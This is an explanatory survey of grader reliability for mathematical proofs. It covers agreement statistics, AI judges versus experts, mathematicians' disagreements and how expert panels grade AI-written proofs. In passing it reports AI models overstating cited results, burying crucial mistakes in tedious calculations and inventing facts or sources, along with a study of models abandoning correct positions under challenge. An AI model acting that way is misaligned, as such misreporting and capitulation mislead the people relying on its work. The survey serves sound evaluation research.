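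Self-consistency measures whether a grader repeats its own verdict. Naik and colleagues gave each AI judge the same proof three times with the same prompt and counted the proofs that received three identical verdicts. Unanimity becomes less likely with more runs. A judge that gives its usual verdict nine times in ten will be unanimous on 82% of proofs over two runs, 73% over three and 59% over five.

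### Where these numbers mislead

Adding a constant to all of a judge's grades doesn't change their correlation with the experts' grades. Suppose the experts give five proofs 5, 4, 3, 1 and 0 points, and a lenient judge gives them 7, 6, 5, 3 and 2. All the correlations are 1, but with a cut-off of 6 the judge passes two proofs and the experts pass none. The signed bias is +2, and weighted kappa is only 0.63.

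Real judges can also rank proofs about equally well but differ in how accurately they mark them. Ma and colleagues tested GPT-4o with a reference solution and marking scheme, and o3 with the marking scheme alone. They ranked proofs of the same problem almost equally well, with Kendall's tau of 0.479 and 0.477. But GPT-4o gave 1.8 points too many on average, while o3 gave 0.4 too few. Their mean absolute errors were 2.2 and 1.1 points. GPT-4o's leniency is acceptable for someone who only wants to pick the best of several proofs, but not for a teacher awarding marks.

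Averages can hide errors on single proofs. A judge that passes 18 of the 30 proofs the experts passed and 12 of the 70 they failed has the same overall pass rate as the experts, 30%, but is wrong about 24 proofs. Correlations between average scores have the same weakness. Luong and colleagues, for example, report high correlations between the average scores their AI grader and the experts gave each model, but they relied on human grades for their main results.

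Kappa also depends on how common correct proofs are. Here is what happens to our judge if it keeps accepting 90% of correct proofs and rejecting 80% of flawed ones:

| Proofs the experts pass | Agreement | Kappa | Balanced accuracy | Judge's passes that the experts also pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 0.70 | 85% | 82% |
| 30% | 83% | 0.63 | 85% | 66% |
| 10% | 81% | 0.40 | 85% | 33% |

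The judge is equally good at telling correct proofs from flawed ones in every row, but its kappa falls from 0.70 to 0.40. Comparing kappas between collections is therefore risky. Experts passed 34% of the proofs in one collection that Grayzel used and 22% in another. That difference alone would lower our judge's kappa from 0.65 to 0.57, yet Grayzel treats kappa as comparable between the two collections. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem, but it stays the same even when correct proofs are so rare that most of the proofs the judge passes are flawed, as the last column shows.

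The last difficulty is that most collections contain several proofs of the same problem, and these are not independent. For instance, *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) includes attempts by five models at each of 272 university-level problems. A judge that misunderstands a problem may misgrade all five attempts, so they provide less evidence than five proofs of different problems.

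Suppose our 100 proofs are five attempts at each of 20 problems. Treating them as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for agreement of about 76% to 90%. If the judge's errors on the same problem have a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 45 proofs, and the interval widens to about 72% to 94%.

An evaluator can calculate the interval without guessing the correlation by drawing 20 problems at random, allowing repeats, keeping all five proofs each time a problem comes up, and recalculating the statistic. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Grayzel did this for 200 proofs of 30 problems. The main finding still held, that the best cheap judges were no worse than the expensive ones, within a margin of five points. But the intervals became wider, and two systems no longer passed a stricter test of equivalence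 to Claude Opus 4.7.

### Agreeing and being right

Reliability means that graders agree with one another, or that a grader agrees with itself, while validity means that their verdicts are right. Graders can be reliable without being valid. The grader that fails every proof always agrees with itself and with any copy of itself. Likewise, two graders who believe that any multiple of 4 and 6 is a multiple of 24 will both pass the flawed proof about p² − 1.

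Norman and colleagues found this combination in AI judges that had to choose the better of two chatbot answers. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for repeating their own verdicts. They also favoured answers based on position in the prompt, departing from an even split by 19 and 13 percentage points respectively, even though each pair appeared in both orders.

Different models can also share a bias. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI judges with three human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. On how acceptable the language was, the judges' scores correlated with one another about as strongly as the humans' did (0.356 and 0.357), but the correlation between judges and humans was only 0.207. On the one criterion with checkable requirements, the judge-human correlation rose to 0.418, compared with 0.474 between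 humans. Proof correctness is closer to that kind of criterion, so the gap may be smaller in mathematics, but the experiment included no proofs.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether rewriting the unclear parts of a rubric resolves disagreement among AI judges. The October 2026 test used five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They graded news summaries, medical conversations and chatbot dialogue, all of which people had already rated.

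Han and Kim split each rubric into separate clauses and had the judges apply them to a development set. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the 23 clauses that caused the most disagreement, showing it the disputed items and the judges' reasons but no human ratings. As a control, they had it rewrite 23 other clauses in the same way. They settled on their hypotheses and tests before the evaluation, which took almost 130,000 requests to the judges.

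On the news summaries, the rewriting raised alpha among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646, a gain of 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092). Alpha was also 0.074 higher than with the control rewrites. But the judges' agreement with the human experts did not improve. Kendall's tau between the judges' average score and the experts' went from 0.501 to 0.494, a change of −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria set in advance.

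Han and Kim suggest that the editor could not know which reading of an unclear clause the human raters had in mind. The same thing could happen with a marking scheme for proofs. Suppose AI judges disagree about whether the hasty proof that 24 divides p² − 1 has a "minor gap". An editor could add to the scheme that any standard fact may go unproved, and all the judges would then pass the proof. If the experts had set the problem to test the fact that the proof leaves unproved, the judges would now agree on the wrong verdict.

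The experiment included no mathematics, three of the five judges came from the same model family as the editor, and the interval does not rule out a small improvement in agreement with the experts. Despite these limits, it is good evidence that agreement between AI judges can rise without a matching rise in agreement with people. Han and Kim recommend using the judges' disagreements to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human grades or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

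### When the experts disagree

All of these comparisons treat the experts' verdicts as correct, but experts make mistakes. Suppose an expert misgrades 10% of proofs and an AI judge is always right. The judge will agree with the expert only 90% of the time, and a study would count the other 10% as the judge's errors. A judge that made exactly the same mistakes as the expert would score 100%. Having several experts grade each proof and settle their differences reduces this problem, but it can't remove mistakes they share.

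For this reason, a study should report how well the experts agree with one another, using the same measure and the same kind of proofs. In *ProofBench*, pairs of experts were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time, so it is unreasonable to demand 95% from an AI judge. However, a judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. In the example above, the perfect judge would agree with either expert on 90% of proofs, while the two experts would agree with each other on only 82%.

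Low agreement between people makes a judge hard to assess. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether models abandon correct positions when challenged, kappa was 0.395 between two human raters and 0.405 to 0.469 between the raters and the AI judge. The judge agreed with the raters about as well as they agreed with each other, but their own agreement was low, and the human comparison covered only 30 items. The evidence is stronger in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), where kappa on one criterion was 0.82 for the judge and 0.82 to 0.91 between pairs of experts.

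A judge's correlation with the average of several raters can't be fairly compared with the correlation between individual raters, because an average is less noisy and so easier to match. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared their judges with the average of all three humans on the checkable criterion, the correlation rose from 0.418 to 0.519, which made the judges look better than the humans, whose correlation with one another was 0.474. It is fairer to set one expert aside and compare both that expert and the judge with the average of the others.

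Graders can disagree without either being mistaken. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* describes items for which a rater could reasonably choose more than one rating, so a single "correct" label is misleading. Grayzel's results suggest that proofs can be like this. A strict panel of three AI judges disagreed with the human grade on 121 of 1,000 proofs, and Grayzel had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 of those without seeing either verdict. It agreed with the humans on 22 and with the panel on 18. GPT-5.5 can make mistakes too, so this doesn't prove that the human grades were wrong. But its decisions typically depended on one technical point, such as whether a solver may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

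## How consistently mathematicians judge proofs by students and colleagues

Researchers in mathematics education studied how people grade proofs long before language models could write proofs worth grading. Their studies have small samples, and most used proofs of a few lines that any mathematician can follow. This makes the graders' disagreements more striking, because difficult mathematics can't explain them.

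### Marks out of ten

Moore (2016), in *Mathematics Professors’ Evaluation of Students’ Proofs*, asked four professors to mark six undergraduate proofs of elementary theorems. In a second interview, the professors reconsidered three of the proofs after reading one another's marks and comments, and marked a seventh proof. On five of the seven proofs, the scores varied by at least 3 points out of 10, which can separate an A from a D on the usual American scale.

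The range of scores among four graders is wider than the usual difference between two of them. For example, scores of 9, 8, 8 and 6 have a range of 3, but two of these graders picked at random would differ by 1.5 points on average, which is still a lot for a short proof.

The professors agreed that the most important features of a well-written proof are correct logic, clarity, fluency and evidence that the student understands the argument. Some paid more attention than others to notation, layout, grammar and punctuation, but all gave these little weight when scoring, so presentation probably explains little of the spread in scores. Moore found that the hard part of grading was judging how serious an error was and what thinking had led to it.

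### Valid or invalid?

Judging a proof valid or invalid requires no decision about points, so mathematicians might agree on it more often. Selden and Selden wrote in 2003 that mathematicians show "remarkably uniform agreement" on validity, but they had tested only eight undergraduates, who did no better than chance on four short proofs. In 2008 Weber gave the same four proofs to eight mathematicians. They agreed unanimously on two proofs, but one mathematician dissented on another and two dissented on the remaining one. *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) recounts these results and adds a new comparison.

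They showed six short proofs to 12 research-active mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University. The first four were attempts at the same theorem, that if 3 divides n² then 3 divides n. Here is how many people in each group accepted each proof:

| Proof | Weak point | Mathematicians (of 12) | Undergraduates (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False statements, and it assumes the conclusion | 0 | 9 |
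| 2 | Sound idea, loosely written | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | Key step has no justification | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | Assumes the conclusion | 0 | 11 |
| 5 (the integral of 1/x is ln x) | Unstated definitions and assumptions about limits | 6 | 11 |
| 6 (infinitely many primes have the form 4k + 1) | Relies on a false claim about prime factors | 0 | 8 |

Every mathematician rejected the three proofs with clear mistakes, but they split almost evenly on Proofs 2, 3 and 5. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated from these counts, is 0.30 for the mathematicians and 0.03 for the undergraduates. The mathematicians' figure depends on the choice of proofs. For Proofs 2, 3 and 5 alone, it would be −0.04, which means slightly less agreement than expected by chance.

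Proof 3, for example, leaves a key claim unproved. It sets n × n equal to 3x and concludes that 3 divides n. That is true because 3 is prime, but the proof never mentions primes. The same argument would fail with 4 in place of 3, since 4 divides 2 × 2 but not 2. The five mathematicians who accepted Proof 3 may have supplied the missing fact. A reader who considers that fact the point of the exercise would reject the proof.

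Proof 5 integrates xᵏ and lets k approach −1. Two mathematicians had doubts about it, but neither pointed to a false step. One couldn't tell which definitions of the logarithm and exponential it relied on, but expected the argument to work. The other called it "probably valid" but worried about how much calculus it assumed.

Inglis and Alcock offer two explanations for such disagreements. Some mathematicians may have missed a problem that others noticed, in which case a short conversation should bring them to agreement. Or they may have different standards for what a proof can leave out.

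Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge one purported proof in undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether to accept it. The researchers then showed those who had accepted the proof a reason that others had given for rejecting it, and most kept to their verdict. This suggests that the mathematicians disagreed because they had different standards, rather than because some had overlooked a problem, although some may have been reluctant to back down.

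Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof, so the mix of specialists on a panel can change the pass rate. Those who rejected the proof were more confident than those who accepted it. A panel that gave more weight to confident graders would therefore have been harsher on this proof.

Graders' descriptions of their own reading can also mislead. Some of Weber's mathematicians said that they first skim a proof for the big picture, but none did so while Weber recorded them. Inglis and Alcock tracked their participants' eye movements and also found no sign of an initial skim. On average, the mathematicians had used half their reading time before they first looked at the last line. They moved back and forth between neighbouring lines more than the students did, apparently looking for the reason that connects one line to the next. The students spent 55%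 of their time on formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians.

Two mathematicians may accept the same step for different reasons. Weber saw some mathematicians test an unexplained step on a few examples, or sketch an informal argument for it, without working out a proof.

### Who wrote the proof

Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, analyse interviews with nine mathematicians at one American university. The interviewers showed each mathematician three proofs in number theory and trigonometry that omitted some details, and said a colleague had presented them in a lecture. The mathematicians generally thought the proofs were good, but most became more critical when the interviewers presented the same proofs as a student's work and asked whether each was correct and how many points out of 10 it deserved. Miller,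 Infante and Weber (2018), in *How mathematicians assign points to student proofs*, had already used these interviews to measure how the marks varied. They found that the mathematicians often gave an instructor's proof full marks but scored the same proof differently when they thought a student had written it.

Mathematicians seem to judge proofs by students and colleagues differently for two reasons. One mathematician admitted to assuming that a colleague's proof would be correct, which could lead a grader to miss an error. Others thought that a gap in a lecture gives students something to work out, while a gap in homework may hide the fact that the student can't fill it. A grader who treats the two gaps differently for this second reason isn't making a mistake.

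The interviews can't show how much each of these contributed. Everyone saw the colleague's version first and was asked whether it would suit a lecture, then was asked how many points the student's version deserved. Asking people whether new information has changed their minds may also encourage them to say yes. In a better test, a random half of the graders would be told that a student wrote the proof and the other half that a colleague did, and both groups would give the same kind of mark.

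The mathematicians also changed their standards from one student to another. One would accept a gap more readily from a student in a real analysis course than from a student in an introduction to proof. Another grew stricter as the semester went on. The three who mentioned the type of assessment would all be more lenient in an exam, where students have little time, than on homework. Graders who imagine different settings may therefore give the same proof different marks.

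Journal referees take the author into account too. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) draws on 95 interviews, 87 of them with journal editors. Referees in mathematics usually know who wrote a paper, and they may check a trusted author's proofs less closely than a newcomer's. They may check more closely when a trusted author moves into an unfamiliar area. Editors defended this as a sensible use of scarce time, since refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours on average. But an error by a well-known mathematician may then get less scrutiny, and the author's name may even make the argument more convincing.

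Referees rarely read a long paper line by line. They look for the steps on which the argument depends, check those in detail, and skip steps they feel sure they could fill in. They seldom find a plain mistake. More often they come to a step they can't follow and ask the author to explain it. The author usually can, but sometimes has to withdraw the paper. The disputes over Proofs 3 and 5 are much like this, except that an exam grader can't ask the author what a step means.

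### Applying somebody else's rubric

Teaching assistants often have to grade by an instructor's standards, whether or not they agree with them. *Autograding Mathematical Induction Proofs with Natural Language Processing* (Zhao, Silva and Poulsen, 2024) measured how well nine graduate students from four institutions could do this. All nine had experience grading induction proofs, which show that a statement holds for a first number (the base case) and that whenever it holds for one number, it also holds for the next.

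Each graduate student graded 60 proofs by undergraduates, 15 for each of four problems, using a rubric with seven items, each marked right or wrong. They had detailed notes and 15 graded examples for every problem, which Zhao and colleagues say is more help than many instructors give. The researchers compared the students' marks with marks that members of their team agreed on after grading the proofs independently and discussing their differences.

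The graduate students matched the team's marks on individual rubric points 86.6% of the time, a figure that is not corrected for chance agreement. If the mismatches were independent, a grader would match the team on all seven points for only about 37% of proofs. The real share is probably higher, because mismatches tend to occur in the same proofs. For instance, one rubric point covers the assumption that the statement holds for one number, and another covers the range of numbers for which the student assumes it. Some graders had trouble separating the two and marked both wrong when only one was.

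Agreement also varied between rubric points. It was 97% on whether students had identified the base case in a problem about adding the first n whole numbers, but 74% on whether they had proved both base cases in another problem. Graders from the university where the researchers had collected the proofs, who knew the rubric better, generally did better than the others. With only nine graders, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that written instructions can't fully replace practice with a particular rubric.

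Some mismatches were slips, while others came from graders reading the rubric differently. For example, one grader marked a point wrong because the student had only implied the range, although the team had accepted an implied range.

### Why graders disagree

The causes of disagreement fall into four groups. The earlier proofs that 24 divides p² − 1 can illustrate all of them:

| Cause | Example | What happens when the graders talk |
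|---|---|---|
| Missed error | One grader doesn't notice that a multiple of 4 and 6 may not be a multiple of 24 | That grader sees the error and changes the mark |
| Different standards for gaps | One grader wants a proof that the product of consecutive even numbers is a multiple of 8, and the other takes it as known | Both see the gap but disagree about whether it matters |
| Different weight for the same fault | Both call the last step invalid, but one takes off 1 point and the other takes off 4 | They agree about the mathematics but not about the mark |
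| Guesses about what the author understood | One grader thinks the solver knew that the factors were consecutive even numbers, and the other doesn't | They disagree about the solver, and the proof may not settle it |

None of these studies measured how often each cause of disagreement occurs. When mathematicians had to accept or reject short proofs, missed errors seem to have caused less disagreement than differing standards for gaps. All 12 mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's study rejected every proof with a clear mistake, and most of the people who accepted the calculus proof in the 2013 study kept their verdict after seeing an objection. Missed errors are probably more common in long papers, because referees skip steps that seem plausible. Moore's professors were awarding points, so they had to judge how serious each fault was and guess at the student's thinking.

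The causes need different remedies. A second reader or more time can catch a missed error. Neither will settle whether a solver may cite a standard fact without proof, so somebody has to decide that before grading starts. Averaging the marks of many graders reduces the effect of individual slips and guesses, but if the whole panel is lenient, the average will be too.

### Do mathematicians agree more than other experts?

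Many mathematicians and philosophers think mathematics is exceptional because mathematicians can always settle a dispute about whether a proof is correct if they work at it long enough. They believe this because every correct proof, in their view, corresponds to a formal derivation that anyone could check in principle. The London Mathematical Society once told a parliamentary committee that when experts examine a mathematical argument "there is no room for disagreement". In *Rigour and Proof*, Tatton-Brown (2023) assumes that mathematicians are good at resolving disputes about validity and tries to explain why.

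This view concerns what mathematicians conclude after discussion, so disagreement on first reading doesn't refute it. The 2013 experiment comes closer to testing it, and the result counts against it, but participants read only one objection, which is much less than a full discussion. Davies and colleagues do cite research in which mathematicians largely agreed about the proofs they saw and disagreed only over unusual cases, such as diagrams and computer-aided proofs.

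In 2010 Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove calculated Cohen's kappa for peer reviewers at conferences in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It was considerably higher than the values other researchers had found in clinical neuroscience and information science. But in *Measuring the Agreement of Mathematical Peer Reviewers* (2022), Löwe argues that kappa can't show whether mathematics is exceptional.

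The reason is that a referee's recommendation combines a check of correctness with an opinion about whether the result is new and interesting enough. Löwe's simple model of refereeing has three quantities:

- e, the share of submissions with a fatal flaw
- m, the chance that a referee detects such a flaw
- p, the chance that a referee who has found no flaw recommends acceptance

If two referees judge each paper independently, then

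κ = p m² e(1 − e) / [(1 − me)(1 − p + pme)].

Suppose 20 of 100 papers have a fatal flaw and both referees detect every one (e = 0.2, m = 1). Both reject those 20, and each recommends half of the other 80 (p = 0.5). If their tastes are unrelated, they will agree on about 40 of the 80, and so on about 60 of the 100 papers. Each referee accepts 40% of all the papers, so chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.6² = 52%. Kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.17. Most readers would take that kappa as a sign of poor agreement, even though these referees never make a mistake about correctness.

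If the referees have similar tastes and agree on 90% of the sound papers, kappa rises to 0.83. It would still be 0.77 if each referee detected only one fatal flaw in ten. A high kappa may therefore reflect little more than a shared taste in mathematics, which Löwe suggests as a possible explanation for the conference results.

m is also hard to interpret because a referee who could find every flaw but checks only 70% of papers carefully will produce the same figures as one who checks every paper carefully and finds 70% of the flaws. Löwe cites a survey of 13 journal editors in which only half thought that referees should check every proof in detail, so differences in effort are likely. Greiffenhagen found that journals often ask only one referee to check correctness, so there may be no second verdict to compare.

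A grading study can avoid part of this problem by asking only about correctness. This means setting p to 1 in the model, and kappa then tracks the referees' ability fairly well. When 20% of papers are flawed, referees who detect 90% of the flaws get a kappa of 0.88, and those who detect half get 0.44. But the model assumes that referees never see a flaw where there is none, which doesn't fit graders who disagree about whether a gap in a proof is a flaw.

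### Choosing the better of two proofs

If graders differ mainly in how harshly they mark, it may help not to ask them for marks. In comparative judgement, a judge sees two proofs and chooses the better one, then moves on to another pair. A statistical model combines the choices of many judges into a single scale. In the common Bradley–Terry model, each proof has a value, and the chance that a judge prefers proof A (with value a) to proof B (with value b) is

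eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

Suppose judges prefer the complete proof about p² − 1 to the hasty one 80% of the time, and the hasty one to the flawed one 90% of the time. The model multiplies these odds, 4 to 1 and 9 to 1, and predicts odds of 36 to 1, or about 97%, that a judge will prefer the complete proof to the flawed one. The scale can therefore compare two proofs that no judge has compared directly. A difference in leniency alone doesn't affect the scale, because a harsh judge and a lenient one can make the same choices.

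Researchers often test the reliability of such a scale by splitting the judges randomly into two groups, building a scale from each group's choices, and checking how closely the two scales match. The method has worked well on tasks related to proof. In *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) found extremely high agreement among 38 mathematicians who assessed how well several proofs of the same proposition explained it. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) used the technique to evaluate short written answers about what mathematicians mean by proof. Davies, Miller and Infante summarise an earlier study of student-written texts that also found high reliability.

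Mathematicians agreed much less when they rated a single proof. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein found widespread disagreement about its beauty, intricacy, precision and usefulness. According to *As Thurston Says*, 112 mathematicians judged how accurately each of twenty adjectives described the proof, and they fell into three groups. One group thought the proof was beautiful, precise and useful, another thought it was useful but neither beautiful nor precise, and the third rated it low on everything. Neither their field nor their career stage explained the split.

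Leniency can't fully explain this, because the second group rated usefulness high and beauty low. Comparing proofs might not have made these mathematicians agree. The two studies also covered different qualities, so they don't show that comparison is generally more reliable than rating.

A high reliability figure applies to the scale built from all the judges' choices, not to individual judges. Errors average out as the number of choices grows, so the scale can be stable even if two judges often disagree about proofs of similar quality. The figure can also be high when a minority of judges consistently prefer a different kind of proof.

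Comparative judgement has a more basic limitation for grading correctness, which is that it only ranks proofs against each other. If every proof in a collection is wrong, one of them will still be ranked first. An evaluator who needs a pass mark can include some proofs that experts have already graded and use their positions on the scale to set the cut-off. The method is also laborious. If each of 100 proofs appears in ten pairs, the judges have to make 500 comparisons, and each one may require checking two proofs line by line.

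## Running a panel of experts to grade AI-written proofs

Mathematicians disagree about even very short proofs, so getting dependable grades takes careful organisation. AI-written proofs bring extra difficulties. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes models that overstate a published result they cite, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Since 2025, several teams have run expert panels to grade AI-written proofs, following much the same steps.

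### Choosing the graders

Graders need to know the mathematics well enough to notice a false step that looks plausible. Former contestants usually grade contest problems. For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues recruited 13 people who had competed at the IMO or reached the final stage of their country's selection. They contacted each person individually to check that they were qualified and motivated, and gave undergraduate problems only to those with the right background. Ma and colleagues used five experts with Putnam or national olympiad experience, while Gonzalez and colleagues used PhD-level graders for university mathematics.

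Answers to research problems need specialist graders. In *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) collected 77 research-level problems from mathematicians and asked each problem's author to grade the models' answers to it. An author knows the area and has already written a solution, but each problem usually has only one author. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) instead asked the problem authors to suggest referees. After several rounds of invitations, they had 30 referees, three for each of the ten problems.

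The 13 graders of the Open Proof Corpus judged 5,062 proofs in four weeks, almost 400 each before counting second readings, while the First Proof referees wrote about three reports each over two days.

### Piloting and calibrating

A pilot reveals unclear instructions while they are still easy to change. In the pilot for the Open Proof Corpus, four experienced graders marked about 300 proofs, and a second person graded roughly 35% of them. The team encouraged the graders to ask about every small ambiguity, then rewrote the instructions.

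The resulting rules settle in advance many questions on which mathematicians disagree. A proof passes if it would earn at least 5 points out of 7. It can lose a point and still pass if it contains a small calculation error, misses an edge case that is easy to settle, or skips a step that takes little reasoning. It fails if the solver calls a step trivial when the reason isn't immediately obvious, leaves out heavy algebra, or extends a pattern without proving it. Solvers may cite any theorem that has a Wikipedia article and that a grader can find online immediately.

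The graders also had to assume that a model didn't know how to prove any step it called trivial, because the models had been told not to skip steps. This may be unfair to some proofs, but it saves graders from guessing what the model understood. Under these rules, the hasty proof that 24 divides p² − 1 would probably pass, since each missing reason takes only a line.

Small differences in such instructions matter. *How to Use the Grading Tool*, from INSAIT, the Sofia institute where several of the corpus's creators work, lists almost the same faults in proofs as the corpus's instructions. But it defines "correct" as a score of 6 or 7 and "incorrect" as 0 or 1. A proof worth 5 points passes under the corpus's rules but fits neither of the tool's definitions.

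Calibration is a trial run in which graders mark the same few proofs separately, compare their marks and agree on how to treat borderline cases. Ma and colleagues ran a calibration phase before the main grading of ProofBench. Some of the calibration proofs should be near the pass mark, because graders learn little from agreeing about a hopeless attempt. The published agreement figure should exclude these proofs, since the graders have already discussed them.

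### Grading and settling differences

Graders shouldn't know which model wrote a proof. Schmitt and colleagues labelled each problem's answers A, B, C and so on, shuffled the labels differently for each grader, and revealed the models' names only after the grader had finished all the answers. Abouzaid and colleagues gave the solutions random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and only the editors knew which system each name stood for.

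These measures stop graders from favouring a particular company's model, but graders still know that an AI wrote the proof. Mathematicians often mark a proof differently when they think a student wrote it, so they may well apply different standards to AI too. An evaluator could test this by mixing in human-written proofs typeset the same way.

To measure agreement, a second person has to grade some of the proofs, ideally a random sample, without seeing the first person's mark. If the organisers send only the doubtful cases for a second reading, agreement will look worse than it is across the whole collection.

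Graders also need a way to decline, because forcing a verdict on a proof they can't judge would produce guesses. In the Open Proof Corpus, graders could abstain if they lacked the expertise or found a proof too convoluted. They could also mark a verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of proofs. A study should report how many proofs graders declined, because those proofs are probably among the hardest, and a panel could otherwise raise its agreement by abstaining more.

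When two graders disagree, somebody has to settle the final grade. The ProofBench experts did this by discussion. In the Open Proof Corpus, a coordinator reviewed disagreements to find out whether a grader had misunderstood something, the instructions were ambiguous, or somebody had overlooked an error. The coordinator also spoke with graders who had many discrepancies. The organisers should keep the original marks, because agreement after a discussion doesn't show how reliable a single grader is.

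Most of the disagreements in the corpus came from overlooked errors. In studies of short proofs by students and colleagues, by contrast, mathematicians mostly saw the same gaps but disagreed about whether they mattered. The difference makes sense because the corpus had detailed rules about gaps and its proofs were long enough for a grader to miss something. Overlooked errors also limit what an evaluator can achieve by rewriting the instructions, since a clearer rule won't make a grader notice a false step.

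Finally, graders should record their reasons. The corpus's graders wrote a short justification for each verdict and could comment on single sentences of a proof. Schmitt and colleagues gave graders a notepad for their own conventions, such as which mistakes to count as calculation errors and which as logic errors, so that they would grade the tenth answer by the same standard as the first. Others can also reuse good records. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned First Proof's referee reports into a list of errors, each with the passage where it occurs, for testing AI verifiers.

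### Three agreement figures that look alike

The three panels report similar headline numbers:

| | Open Proof Corpus | ProofBench | IMProofBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Pass/fail | 0 to 7 | 0 to 3 |
| Proofs compared | About 10% of 5,062 | 41% of 435 | 144 pairs of grades on 43 problems |
| Same grade | 90.4% | – | 56.2% |
| Within one point | – | 87.5% | 89.6% |
| Same grade, if graders picked at random | 50% | 12.5% | 25% |
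| Within one point, if graders picked at random | – | 34% | 62.5% |

The last two rows are calculated as if graders chose every grade equally often, which real graders don't. They still show why 87.5% on ProofBench is more impressive than 89.6% on IMProofBench. On a scale with only four grades, the grades of two people who never read the proofs would be within one point of each other most of the time.

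A one-point difference also means more on the shorter scale. IMProofBench gives 3 for a complete solution and 2 for major progress, so graders within one point of each other may disagree about whether the model solved the problem. Schmitt and colleagues describe agreement on the overall score as high, at about 90%, but that figure counts scores within one point of each other as agreement. The graders gave the same score only 56.2% of the time.

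The 90.4% agreement for the Open Proof Corpus is the share of double-graded proofs that received identical verdicts, uncorrected for chance. Experts passed 43% of the whole corpus. If the double-graded proofs had the same pass rate, chance agreement would be 51% and Cohen's kappa about 0.80. Converting any of these figures into another requires the individual grades.

The second graders on IMProofBench also differed from the regular graders, who wrote the problems. The second graders sometimes failed a correct solution because they didn't know that a result the model cited existed and applied. Schmitt and colleagues reasonably expect this to happen less with the regular graders, so the 56.2% may understate how reliable the regular grades are, by an unknown amount. The 144 comparisons also overlap, because three people grading one answer produce three pairs.

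IMProofBench's graders agreed less often when they had to identify the type of error. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but 74.4% on whether the model had invented a fact or a source, 70.4% on whether it had made a calculation error and 66.7% on whether its logic was faulty. The last figure is close to chance. Graders found faulty logic in 40% of the answers by Claude Opus 4.6, the highest rate of any model. At that rate, graders would agree 52% of the time by chance, and kappa would be only about 0.3. A breakdown of errors by type therefore deserves much less trust than a pass rate from the same panel.

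### How often is a single grader wrong?

Agreement between graders doesn't directly show how often each one makes a mistake. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate this by assuming that every grader has the same chance p of giving the wrong verdict on any proof, and that two graders' mistakes are independent. Two graders agree if both are right, with probability (1 − p)², or both are wrong, with probability p². So

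0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²,

which gives p ≈ 0.05, or one wrong verdict in 20.

The weak point is independence. If an error is hard to see, both graders may miss it, and their agreement then looks like evidence that the proof is sound. We can work out how much this matters without assuming independence. When two graders disagree on a pass-or-fail verdict, exactly one of them is wrong. Their average error rate is therefore

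½ × (share of proofs on which they disagree) + (share on which both are wrong).

The graders disagreed on 9.6% of proofs, so the first term is 4.8%. If their errors were independent, the second term would be about 0.3%, for a total of about 5%. But if both graders were wrong on the same 5% of proofs because they missed the same errors, the error rate would be almost 10%, and they would still agree 90.4% of the time. The 5% estimate is therefore close to a minimum, apart from sampling error.

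Graders' mistakes may be spread unevenly across proofs even if they are independent. Most disagreements came from overlooked errors, which lead graders to pass flawed proofs. If every mistake was of this kind and 57% of the proofs were flawed, all the disagreements would fall on the flawed proofs, and a single grader would pass about 9% of them. Anyone who uses the corpus to test an AI judge should allow for this unevenness.

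More double-grading can't reveal errors that every grader misses. To check for these, an evaluator could slip in some proofs with known mistakes, or have specialists spend much longer on a few proofs that both graders passed.

### Agreeing a mark at the IMO

The IMO settles marks through an older system called coordination. Each country's team leader and deputy study their own students' scripts and decide what marks to ask for. They then meet coordinators, mathematicians appointed by the host country, who have read the same scripts. The two sides go through each solution and agree on a mark, using a marking scheme approved by the jury of team leaders. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to more senior coordinators and, as a last resort, to the jury.

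The leaders and coordinators have different jobs, unlike two anonymous graders. The leaders look for every point their students might deserve, including in solutions that are badly written or in a language the coordinators can't read. The coordinators for a problem see many countries' attempts at it, so they can keep the marks consistent. The two sides decide the final mark together, and the process doesn't measure how well two independent graders agree.

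An AI model has no team leader to argue for its marks, and companies have had their entries graded in different ways. In 2025, IMO coordinators marked the solutions of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think by the same criteria as the students' and gave it 35 points out of 42. OpenAI also announced 35 points, but from three former IMO medallists who marked the proofs independently and then reached a unanimous decision. In 2026, official graders marked NVIDIA's entry, while Anthropic relied mostly on AI judges. Comparisons of such scores should take into account who awarded them.

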